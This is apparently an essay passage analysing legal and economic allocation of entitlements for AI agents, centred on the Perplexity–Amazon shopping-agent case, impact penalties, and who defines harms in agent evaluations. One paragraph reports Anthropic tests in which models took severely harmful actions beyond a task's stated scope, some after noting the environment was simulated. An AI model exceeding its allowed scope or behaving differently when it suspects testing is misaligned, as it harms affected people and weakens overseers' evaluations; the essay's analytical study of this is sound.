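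The two courts considered the same software but disagreed about whose act, and so whose permission, mattered. This partly resembles *Bryant v Lefever*, where the judges treated the smoke as the neighbour's own doing once they had decided that the builder could keep his wall. But the appeals judges in the Amazon case had to interpret the word "access" in a statute, and their account of the screenshots describes how the software works. One could agree that the customer does the accessing and still think that Amazon may set conditions for its customers. The case therefore shows that deciding who acted can determine who bears a loss, but it does not show that the judges first assumed a right and worked backwards.

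The panel also thought an injunction would burden Perplexity unnecessarily and restrict the development of new AI technology, according to Retail Insight Network. It found that the balance of hardship and the public interest both favoured Perplexity. This is close to Coase's comparison of the losses on each side. But American courts routinely make that comparison before granting a preliminary injunction, so it is weak evidence of how they would allocate rights after a trial.

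The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the district court. Retail Insight Network notes that the panel confined its ruling to the facts before it and did not settle broader principles for AI agents or their liability under other laws. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers writing for retailers, still call the decision an "early and influential guidepost". The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had opposed Amazon's broad reading of the law in the appeal, and the institute welcomes the outcome in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

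In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the injunction protected Amazon with a property rule, so Perplexity would have needed Amazon's consent to enter. Without the injunction, Perplexity still has no established right to enter. Amazon can try to detect the assistant, and Perplexity can decline to help. For now the result may depend on which company has better engineers, as Calabresi and Melamed would have expected. Smith's idea that people have settled in advance what counts as an invasion works well for fences, but they haven't settled whether a customer's software counts as the customer. Software that could bargain for entry would face the same uncertainty, because it would need to know which side should pay.

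An impact penalty in the shopping agent wouldn't settle the dispute, because it would measure only what the agent does to Amazon, not what Amazon does to the customer by blocking the agent. Suppose Amazon also used an AI system to keep agents out and gave that system an impact penalty. If inaction were the baseline for both, the shopping agent would be penalized for entering the store, and the blocking system would be penalized for turning away a customer's purchase. Which system held back would depend on their task rewards and values of λ, and competing companies would have little reason to set these for each other's benefit.

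### Who writes the answer key

Someone also has to decide what counts as an unwanted effect when deployed agents are tested. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's scenarios for measuring how well models follow its Spec. The company wrote both the rules and the test, which is reasonable for checking whether its own training worked. OpenAI reports that newer models comply more, but that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by more recent policies. Moving the rule on side effects to user level could also raise compliance scores. An agent that obeyed a user's instruction to ignore side effects might fail under the old rule and pass under the new one, even though the consequences for everyone outside the conversation were the same.

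Anthropic built tests modelled on the break-ins, including one exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope, so the right response is to give up. In a replication of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the later models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. Anthropic decided where the scope ended, but almost anyone would have set the same limit.

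Other test designers have had to make more debatable choices. The standards in *Task Success Is Not Enough* and *VeriHarm-Bench* mostly protect the user or whoever owns the computer. These choices are evidence of which entitlements the designers have in mind, but they can't show how often agents harm people whose claims the designers never considered.

A test based on Comet would be harder to grade, because courts have described the same behaviour by the agent differently. On 10 March 2026, a grader could have cited a new court order to mark every purchase on Amazon as unauthorised access. By 5 August, a higher court had described the same purchases as the customer's own visits to the store.

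A test's author could instead publish a record of every change an agent made and who gained or lost by it, without marking any change as a violation. People who disagree about shops and shoppers could then use the same results, although a developer who wanted to train an agent on those results would have to choose which losses the agent should avoid.
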